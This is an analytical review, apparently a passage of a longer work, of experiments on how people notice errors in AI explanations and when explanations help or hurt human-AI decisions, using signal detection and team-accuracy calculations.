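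Most experiments record only the final decision, not whether people suspected an error or checked for one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle false AI output. It separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it, successfully or not) and from reliance. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. So when people in an experiment follow wrong advice, it is often unclear whether they never looked for an error, looked and missed it, or found it and followed the advice anyway.

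### Which errors readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI explanations and asked people whether they saw any. An AI model reasoned step by step about 400 moral situations, each a picture with a short description, and judged the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. Half the verdicts were right, meaning that they matched the labels in the source dataset. The study showed each of 800 people in the US one situation with an explanation and a verdict. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

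Some explanations were clean. In the others, the researchers made one of three changes:

- An omission deletes a sentence that the verdict depends on and smooths over the gap.
- A contradiction reverses a sentence so that it conflicts with the rest.
- A hallucination adds a detail that is in neither the picture nor the description.

For the woman with the collapsed lung, leaving out her raised diaphragm would be an omission, and the catheter would be a hallucination.

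| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People reported errors in 15.5% of the clean explanations, so some of their reports about flawed explanations were probably false alarms too. Contradictions and hallucinations raised the reporting rate by more than 50 percentage points, and omissions raised it by only 24. A reader can point to a false sentence, but has to know what an explanation should include to notice an omission. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

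Omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that six AI models had written without the researchers' edits. When the models checked the same explanations as the participants, they also missed many omissions, catching 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. A prompt that asked specifically about missing premises raised detection of omissions to 90%, but it also led to false alarms on half the error-free explanations.

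Participants probably detected errors more often than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers asked everyone directly whether there was an error, and nobody asks a doctor that when they read an AI's report.

Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. Park and colleagues used phrases such as "without doubt" in some explanations and words such as "might" and "perhaps" in others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages must include explanations without errors, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, real or imagined, whether or not it also made them worse at finding real ones. The drop in reported errors was largest for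 omissions.

### Agreeing with the answer and missing the flaw

Participants who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict almost as much as those who had read an explanation without one (4.08 versus 4.21), while those who reported the error agreed less (3.30). Park and colleagues conclude that people often overlook flaws when they agree with the outcome, but they also say their data don't show that agreement reduces attention. Their results for right and wrong verdicts support the second, more cautious statement.

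| Explanation | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

People reported far more errors when the verdict was wrong, even if the explanation contained no planted hallucination. Planting one raised the rate of reported errors by 47 points when the verdict was right and 51 points when it was wrong, so people seem to have been about equally good at spotting planted errors in both cases. But people who disliked a verdict were more willing to say that something was wrong with the reasoning.

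The same table gives an idea of how noticing errors affects acceptance. Hallucinations lowered agreement with right verdicts by 1.18 points and with wrong verdicts by 0.47, whereas a useful warning sign would lower agreement with wrong verdicts more. However, most people had already rejected the wrong verdicts, so their agreement had less room to fall. They could also judge the behaviour for themselves, so they had less use for the explanation than a doctor who can't decide between pneumonia and a collapsed lung.

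Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used questions that people could not easily answer themselves. They asked 308 Americans eight factual questions each, from a set of 12 that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had got right. An AI called Theta gave an answer, which was right half the time, and some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. (Theta was fictional, and the researchers had prepared its responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity.)

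Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't (p = .002). They agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation. A contradiction therefore cancelled the extra persuasion an explanation provides, but did little more.

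In all three cases, the answer was wrong and the explanation included true facts that contradicted it. For example, Theta's answer was that skin contains more water than lungs, but its explanation gave the correct percentages, which are higher for lungs. Readers could use this conflict to spot the error, as they could with ChatGPT's account of where Charles Evans Hughes died.

Kim and colleagues couldn't measure the harm contradictions do when the answer is right, because none of their explanations for right answers contained one. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, contradictions lowered agreement with right verdicts from 5.86 to 4.62, so the harm could be considerable. The benefit when the answer is wrong is also uncertain, because the evidence for it comes from only three questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less believable anyway.

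### Checking the advice through the explanation

A reader can notice a false statement and still not know whether the advice is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, build a general theory of explanations around this problem. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the advice. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone makes a decision with an AI's advice, the purpose of an explanation is to help them judge whether this particular piece of advice is right. (Explanations have other uses, such as finding faults in a model, but the argument doesn't cover them.)
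2. People who can't judge this must either accept the advice on trust or ignore it. The human-AI team then can't do better than both the AI alone and the person alone.
3. To judge the advice from its explanation, people must be able to use the explanation to verify the answer, and with less effort than solving the problem would take.
4. Most explanations describe what influenced the AI, which does not settle whether its answer is correct. An AI can have a credible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one.
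5. Many tasks allow no easy check, whatever the explanation. Nobody can verify today whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release.

They conclude that explanations will rarely help a person and an AI perform better together than either would alone. On this view, whether an explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning matters little for a single decision. An explanation the AI made up afterwards is good enough if it lets the person check the answer.

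Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Suppose the AI is asked whether there is a way out, says yes, and draws a route. Anyone can follow the line and see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. If the line does cross a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer may still be right because there may be another way out. They also imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which one is nearest. They expect a route to the AI's chosen exit to be of little help, because the reader would need the routes to all three to compare them.

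The woman's X-ray is more like the maze with three exits. A doctor can verify that she has an opacity, but needs evidence about both pneumonia and a collapsed lung to choose between them. Readers may therefore be able to check every statement in an explanation easily and still be unable to check the advice.

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

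This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Multiple-choice questions about long texts appear on both sides of the table, with interactive explanations in the successful case but not in the failed one. That difference may well matter, but the evidence would be more convincing if someone had rated, before seeing the results, how easy the explanations were to check.

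The third premise is also too strong. If an AI's explanation mentions a catheter that isn't in the X-ray, the error doesn't verify or refute a diagnosis of pneumonia, but it does suggest that the AI has misread the X-ray, so a doctor can reasonably trust the diagnosis less. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree, and they accept that glaring errors in an explanation can help. But if every useful clue counts as partial verification, the theory is nearly circular, because any explanation that helps people recognise right advice would count as verifiable. To be informative, the theory needs a measure of how easy an explanation is to check that doesn't depend on whether the explanation helped.

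Uncertain outcomes also create a problem for the usual definition of overreliance. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical records and identical AI advice. One repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice counts as correct for one and as overreliance for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow whoever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. By that standard, a doctor who accepts "pneumonia" for the woman may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

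### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, come closer to an independent measure by varying how hard it is to check the AI's answer. They argue that people choose, not always consciously, between doing a task themselves, checking the AI's answer and accepting it unchecked, based on the effort each option takes and what they stand to gain from being right.

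In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

p × d × v > c

Checking advice is worthwhile when p × d × v is greater than c, where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal this, v is the value of catching the mistake, and c is the effort of checking, valued in money. Suppose that catching a mistake is worth £2, the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, and a check reveals half of its mistakes. Checking is then worth up to £0.25 of effort. If the AI improves and is wrong only one time in 20, checking is worth up to £0.05, and a sensible person will do less of it. Errors that are hard to spot, such as omissions, also make checking less worthwhile, because they lower d.

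Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, because checking the AI's route saved a lot of work. Overreliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to understand or paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

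This may explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. When people answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's argument can take about as much effort as reading the passage. They then gain little by checking, and some will accept the AI's answer unchecked.

The account is hard to refute, however, because it depends on how difficult and how worthwhile checking seems to the person. If people fail to make an easy check, one can always say that it seemed hard to them or that they thought the AI was probably right. The maze studies avoid this problem by setting the difficulty and the pay in advance, but nobody controls both outside the laboratory.

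A maze also requires no special knowledge, so anyone who makes the effort will probably find the mistake. In many real tasks, people can make the effort and still miss a mistake. Physicians using the dermatology system CORA had to read and rate every cited passage, yet they often judged that passages supported wrong answers. The bird experts were better than the non-experts at keeping a right answer when the AI contradicted it, presumably because they knew more about birds, not because they tried harder. Making errors easier to check for will most help people who would recognise an error if they looked.

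### Giving readers the evidence

If the ability to check an answer is what matters, showing people sources should help them more than explaining the answer. Kim and colleagues varied explanations and sources separately, so they can compare the two.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
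| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions on which most people's guesses are wrong.)

Explanations alone raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these two effects of sources was significant (p = .002), so sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people agreed with right answers about 5 points less often with sources alone than with an explanation alone. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

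Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% for those who had no sources. The people who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, unlike the invented and broken references that reassured people in Li and Aral's experiment.

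In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

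This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

In every group, people used right verdicts at least 36 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Fok and Weld would predict this if people were checking the verdicts against the documents, since the explanations added little to what the documents already contained.

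Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence has powerful effects, but their experiment can't establish this, because every participant had access. People might have recognised some of the wrong verdicts without it. The participants' choices are also hard to compare with those in other experiments. Participants who were unsure could choose more research without penalty, whereas Kim and colleagues made people commit to an answer. Although participants could open both documents with a click, they still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts and left more than a quarter of the right ones unused.

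Explanations discouraged people from looking at the evidence. In the group with no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the AI more used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). Neither habit did measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations often quoted or summarised the documents. They could do more harm when an explanation misdescribes its evidence, because the people who trust the AI most would be the least likely to find out.

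In an early version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. Participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit so that people would pay attention to the AI. An AI may be most useful for finding evidence when the person using it has the time and skill to read that evidence.

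### Marking or hiding doubtful statements

Instead of leaving readers to find false statements, a system could highlight them or take them out. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared these options with 148 employees of IBM. Participants read short biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people, in which on average 43% of the statements were false. They then judged whether one statement about the person was correct, using the biography and, if they wished, a link to Wikipedia. Each participant saw one of five versions:

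| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Belief in the AI's trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

People did better when the false parts were missing or vague than when they were highlighted. Neither approach differed significantly from leaving the text alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that highlighting harms judgements or that hiding the false parts improves them. Surprisingly, marking the false statements did not help people recognise them. People may have relied on the highlighting instead of checking, since they opened the link less often, but that difference was not significant either.

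The comparison favours hiding false statements in two ways. First, human annotators identified the false statements, so the researchers removed or blurred only those. An automatic system would also remove some true statements and leave some false ones. Second, people who never saw a false statement could hardly be misled by it, so their better judgements don't mean that they had become better at spotting errors.

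Applying the result to explanations is risky because the biographies contained no separate advice. Deleting the mention of the catheter from the explanation of the man's pneumonia removes a reason to doubt a correct diagnosis. Deleting it from the explanation of the woman's diagnosis removes the only clue that the diagnosis might be wrong, and the statements that remain may all be true. A system that reliably deletes false statements could therefore make an explanation misleading by removing the evidence that the advice is wrong. It would also leave gaps, and readers found omissions the hardest flaw to notice.

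### Learning an adviser's record

People who can't check an explanation might still learn from experience how far to trust the AI. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments on persuasion. In the first two, students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. Over the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about. The table shows how often it then changed the student's mind.

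| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The model's record made a difference only when students received the correct answers. Those students became warier of a model that had been wrong, although 61% still gave in to one that had just misled them four times in a row. The two columns come from separate experiments, with 123 and 128 students, but the third experiment randomly assigned people to receive the answers or not and showed the same pattern.

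Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw mistakes. Students who learned the answers sided with the always-wrong model in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. A good record had less room to raise trust, because people already tended to believe the model.

Some of the students who never learned the answers seemed to sense a difference. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the adviser was incorrect, they rated the always-right model 3.0 and the always-wrong model 4.0. Yet they followed both about equally often in the last conversation. So people may not act on their sense that an adviser is unreliable.

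The design made it unusually hard for students to learn how reliable the model was without being told. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two, and the model agreed with the student on half of them. Students therefore couldn't use their own knowledge to judge the model. In ordinary life, people are more often right when they are confident, so they can recognize an unreliable AI when it contradicts what they know. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, earlier experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung found that people could learn a human adviser's quality without feedback. The study therefore doesn't show that people can never learn an AI's record without seeing the answers. The risk of misjudging an AI is greatest when people know little about the subject, which is also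 when they are most likely to ask for advice.

The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers, and all participants learned the correct answers. In the last conversation, the model changed people's minds 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. Human advisers did so 51% and 45% of the time, a difference that was not significant. People may have expected an AI that had been right four times to stay right, without expecting the same of a person.

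Human advisers were more persuasive when they were right (65%) than when they were wrong (33%). Much of this gap came from advisers told to argue against their own first answer. These advisers succeeded 74% of the time when the answer they defended was right and 26% when it was wrong, perhaps because people struggle to make a good case for something false that they don't believe. The model's gap was smaller, with 78% success when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, but the experiment was too small to show that models and people really differ in this way.

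An adviser's record is also a poor substitute for checking the advice itself. A doctor who knows that the AI is right about nine X-rays in ten still does not know which readings are wrong. Learning the record also requires knowing the correct diagnoses, which may not be clear until days later, when doctors can see whether a patient has responded to antibiotics, and may never be known.

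## When an explanation improves decisions

An AI's record can't tell a doctor which advice is wrong, but it does determine what an explanation has to achieve to be useful. Suppose the doctor can only accept or reject the advice, and rejecting wrong advice counts as a correct decision. Let p be the share of advice that is right, R the share of right advice the doctor accepts, and W the share of wrong advice the doctor accepts. Then

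team accuracy = pR + (1 − p)(1 − W)

The first term counts right advice accepted and the second counts wrong advice rejected. An explanation is useful for these decisions if it raises the total. If it changes R by ΔR and W by ΔW, team accuracy changes by pΔR − (1 − p)ΔW, so the explanation helps when

p × ΔR > (1 − p) × ΔW

An explanation that raises R and lowers W helps for any p. An explanation that raises both helps only if the rise in W is less than p/(1 − p) times the rise in R. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 when the AI is right half the time, about 2.3 when it is right 70% of the time, and 19 when it is right 95% of the time.

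### When persuasion pays

In this invented example, a persuasive explanation makes the doctor accept more advice, both right and wrong, with a larger increase for wrong advice. Another explanation exposes some of the AI's errors and doesn't change how often the doctor accepts right advice. The last three columns give team accuracy.

| Explanation | R | W | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
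| None | 70% | 40% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Persuasive | 80% | 55% | 62.5% | 69.5% | 78.3% |
| Exposes errors | 70% | 25% | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

The persuasive text makes decisions worse when the AI is right half the time, has no net effect at 60%, and improves decisions above that. At 95%, it helps much more than the text that exposes errors, because the AI makes very few errors and doctors mostly go wrong by rejecting good advice. Accepting all the advice would work even better at that accuracy. The calculation assumes that R and W stay the same as the AI improves, but real doctors would probably accept more of its advice.

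The persuasive text still makes each of the AI's errors harder to catch. In 1,000 cases with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the text reduces the doctor's mistakes from 305 to about 218. But the AI gives wrong advice in 50 of those cases, and the doctor now accepts it in about 28 of them instead of 20, so the chance of catching any particular error drops from 60% to 45%.

Team accuracy weights all mistakes equally. If accepting wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the explanation helps only when p × ΔR > k × (1 − p) × ΔW. With the persuasive text and an AI that is right 95% of the time, k must be below about 13. A missed cancer could easily be more than 13 times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, in which case the text does harm even though it raises team accuracy by almost nine points.

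Explanations could also make errors harder to catch without changing how much advice people accept. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge, while they accepted about as much advice as before. The paper's interpretation is that explanations replaced independent checking, although eye movements alone can't establish that people missed more errors.

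### Discernment and willingness to accept

A rise in R can mean that the doctor has become better at recognising right advice or merely more willing to accept any advice. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. The model assumes that every piece of advice seems more or less credible to the reader, that right advice seems more credible on average, and that the reader accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. Credibility follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong advice. Two numbers then describe the reader:

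d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ × [z(R) + z(W)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The number d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average credibility of right advice and that of wrong advice. It measures discernment, and a d′ of 0 means the reader has none. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the reader accepts advice readily, and a positive c means the reader is reluctant to accept it.

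Without an explanation, the invented doctor has a d′ of 0.78 and a c of −0.14. The persuasive text leaves d′ almost unchanged at 0.72 but moves c to −0.48, so it mainly makes the doctor more willing to accept advice. The text that exposes errors raises d′ to 1.20 and moves c only to 0.08.

The best threshold for rejecting advice depends on how often the AI is right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for people who check AI-assisted work for errors. If the AI is right with probability p and all mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should reject advice only when the impression it makes is at least p/(1 − p) times as likely to come from wrong advice as from right advice. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, that ratio is 19 to 1. A doctor with a d′ of 0.78 would hardly ever have evidence that strong and should accept almost all the advice. If accepting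 wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting right advice, the required ratio falls to 1.9 to 1. A high W is therefore not in itself a sign of poor judgement, and the paper describes over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes".

People are often too reluctant to accept AI advice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions in medicine, fact-checking and other fields, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they adopted right advice in only 34% of cases and kept their own right answer against wrong advice in 80%. Those rates imply weak discernment (a d′ of about 0.4) and a bias towards rejecting advice (a c of about 0.6), even though the AI was usually more accurate than the people it advised.

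Four of the datasets also included tests of explanations, in 16 versions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of explanations improving discernment or making people more willing to accept advice. Few of these explanations resembled the paragraphs that language models now write, since many were highlighted words, heat maps or similar examples.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows that people can become more willing to follow advice without getting better at telling whether it is right. Some participants saw that the AI's assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the car's specifications. They followed the advice more often, although the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right and could only change people's willingness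 to follow it. Written explanations in the same experiment also made people follow both right and wrong advice more often. When an AI is right three times in four, an equal rise in acceptance of right and wrong advice still raises team accuracy.

### Five ways to explain an exam answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text on problems that participants could follow but mostly could not solve. They recruited high school graduates online and showed each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. An AI model, DeepSeek R1, had answered half of the problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgement.

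Five groups of 25 people took part. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw an explanation from another model, which was told to explain why the answer was correct. The third saw R1's reasoning trace, the working it had written before answering, and the fourth saw a summary of that trace. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer. The last three columns of this table follow from the first two.

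| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers (R) | Accepted wrong answers (W) | Gap, in points | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 | −0.19 |

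Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and supporting explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They say that only the group shown these arguments accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group with no explanation. But in their table, people who saw the summary or the trace also did better on both counts, although the trace group's advantage on wrong answers was only 0.2 points. The trace group had the largest gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, and the highest d′. Even the supporting explanation widened this gap, raising acceptance by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones.

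The arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers the most, by 7.3 points, and left the criterion unchanged, whereas the trace made people both more discerning and more willing to accept answers. Which is better depends on how often the AI is right. With half the answers wrong, as here, both give a team accuracy of about 60%. If the same acceptance rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, team accuracy would be about 74% with the trace, 72% with the supporting explanation and 67% with the arguments for and against.

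The study is too small to rank the explanations, and it includes no significance tests. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The gap was 14.6 points wider with arguments for and against than with no explanation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +34 points. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats judgements by the same person as independent. The advantage of the trace over no explanation is just as uncertain. Half the judgements also concerned the same four problems, so the results may depend heavily on the particular errors R1 made on two of them.

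Palod and colleagues did not rate the accuracy of the texts, but a sound derivation can't lead to a wrong answer, so any text that argued for a wrong answer must have contained a false step or a gap. The arguments against an answer are harder to classify. For an integral that R1 had evaluated correctly, the text listed mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong. These warnings are true and would fit almost any calculus problem. They may have lowered people's confidence in general more than they pointed to a particular error, but that should have raised c, which barely changed.

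Whether participants found a trace helpful was only a weak sign of whether the answer was right, but they relied on it heavily. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that the answer was right in about 55% of the first group and 44% of the second.

### Logic questions and forecasts

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a written explanation helping people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Eighty university students each answered ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on six of them. In this table, "recovery" means rejecting the wrong advice and choosing the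 right answer. This is stricter than rejection alone because the student must still pick the right answer from the three remaining options.

| What came with the advice | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
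| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations raised agreement with right advice by 26.7 points and recovery from wrong advice by 20 points, so they would help whatever share of the AI's advice is right (p). Students who saw these explanations were also the only group to score above 60%, the accuracy they would have reached by always following the AI. Even so, they failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

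The gain in overall accuracy was statistically significant. The gain in recovery is less certain, since it comes from 20 people per group and only four questions with wrong advice. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which is probably a copying error, so it is unclear whether the gain in recovery is significant.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found no such benefit. They gave 320 people short records of real individuals and asked them to predict either whether a student had passed a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. A quarter of the participants saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

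People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was smaller and only marginally significant with persuasive explanations, and smaller still with extremely persuasive ones, which some readers may have found suspicious. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which suggests that the explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. About 30% of people outperformed the AI when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% for the two persuasive styles, but this difference wasn't significant.

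The team-accuracy formula shows why reliance can increase with little change in accuracy. If an explanation raises R and W by the same amount, accuracy changes by 2p − 1 times that amount. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, raising both by five points adds only two points of accuracy, which an experiment of this size might not detect. If W rises by more than R, as it seems to have done here, the gain is even smaller.

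#### What differs between the tasks

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader who follows the explanation can check its argument against the passage. A student's record doesn't settle whether the student passed, so GPT-4o could correctly mention regular study and few absences for someone who went on to fail, and checking the record would not reveal that the prediction was wrong. Fok and Weld's argument about verification would predict this pattern. The exam problems in the study by Palod and colleagues are an intermediate case, because the answers could be checked in principle, but mostly not by these readers.

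The explanations also differed in which answers they covered. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to describe in a sentence or two how each answer option related to the question, while Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain only its own prediction. A student who reads about all four options can compare them, and may find that the description of a rejected option makes it sound right. In this respect, the LSAT explanations were closer to arguments for and against than to a supporting explanation.

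The results of another experiment by Cohen and colleagues would be consistent with either account. People chose the missing panel of a visual pattern, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained only the option it selected as best. People who saw these explanations agreed with 84.2% of right advice but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong advice, the lowest recovery rate among the four kinds of AI help. The differences between the kinds of help were not significant (p = .055 for recovery), and each group worked on a different selection of puzzles. The researchers suggest that words may suit verbal problems better than spatial ones.

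Other differences could matter just as much. ChatGPT-5 is a newer model than GPT-4o and may have written better explanations. The LSAT participants were science and engineering students who earned money for every right answer, while Marusich and colleagues paid members of the public a flat $5. An experiment that gave the same people one-sided and all-options explanations of the same questions would isolate the effect of the explanation's content. Until someone runs it, the LSAT result shows that text alone can improve discernment, but not which feature of the text was responsible.

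### Are more accurate explanations always better?

None of these experiments varied the accuracy of the explanations while keeping the advice the same. Many people would nevertheless take it for granted that a more accurate explanation is better, and the reasoning behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of an explanation that comes with advice is to help the reader decide well.
2. People decide better the more true beliefs, and the fewer false ones, they have about the case.
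3. A more accurate explanation gives the reader more true beliefs about the case and fewer false ones.
4. So, whatever the advice, a more accurate explanation leads to a better decision.

The first premise is reasonable for a doctor who must decide about a patient now, though a student may read the same text mainly to learn. The third is true only if the reader believes the text and draws no false conclusions from it. A doctor who reads about an opacity in the woman's right lung may assume that the system would have mentioned anything else important, and wrongly conclude that her diaphragm is normal.

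The second premise is the weakest. In the woman's case, the accurate text supports the wrong diagnosis, while the text about the left lung and the catheter gives an attentive doctor a reason to doubt that diagnosis. The decision depends on whether the doctor's beliefs distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung, and a doctor can gain many true beliefs that don't help with this.

#### The objection from borrowed credit

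This suggests an objection to the conclusion: making an explanation of wrong advice more accurate gives the advice credit it doesn't deserve. The main evidence is the chest X-ray experiment, which is only suggestive because the accurate and inaccurate texts accompanied different X-rays. But the objection doesn't depend on people being irrational, as an invented example can show.

Suppose that an AI is right 70% of the time, and that a visible factual error appears in 10% of its explanations of right advice and 60% of its explanations of wrong advice. A doctor who rejects the advice whenever the explanation contains an error accepts 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and team accuracy is 81%. If the developer then removes every error from the explanations without improving the advice, the doctor can no longer tell right advice from wrong and accepts all of it, so team accuracy falls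 to 70%.

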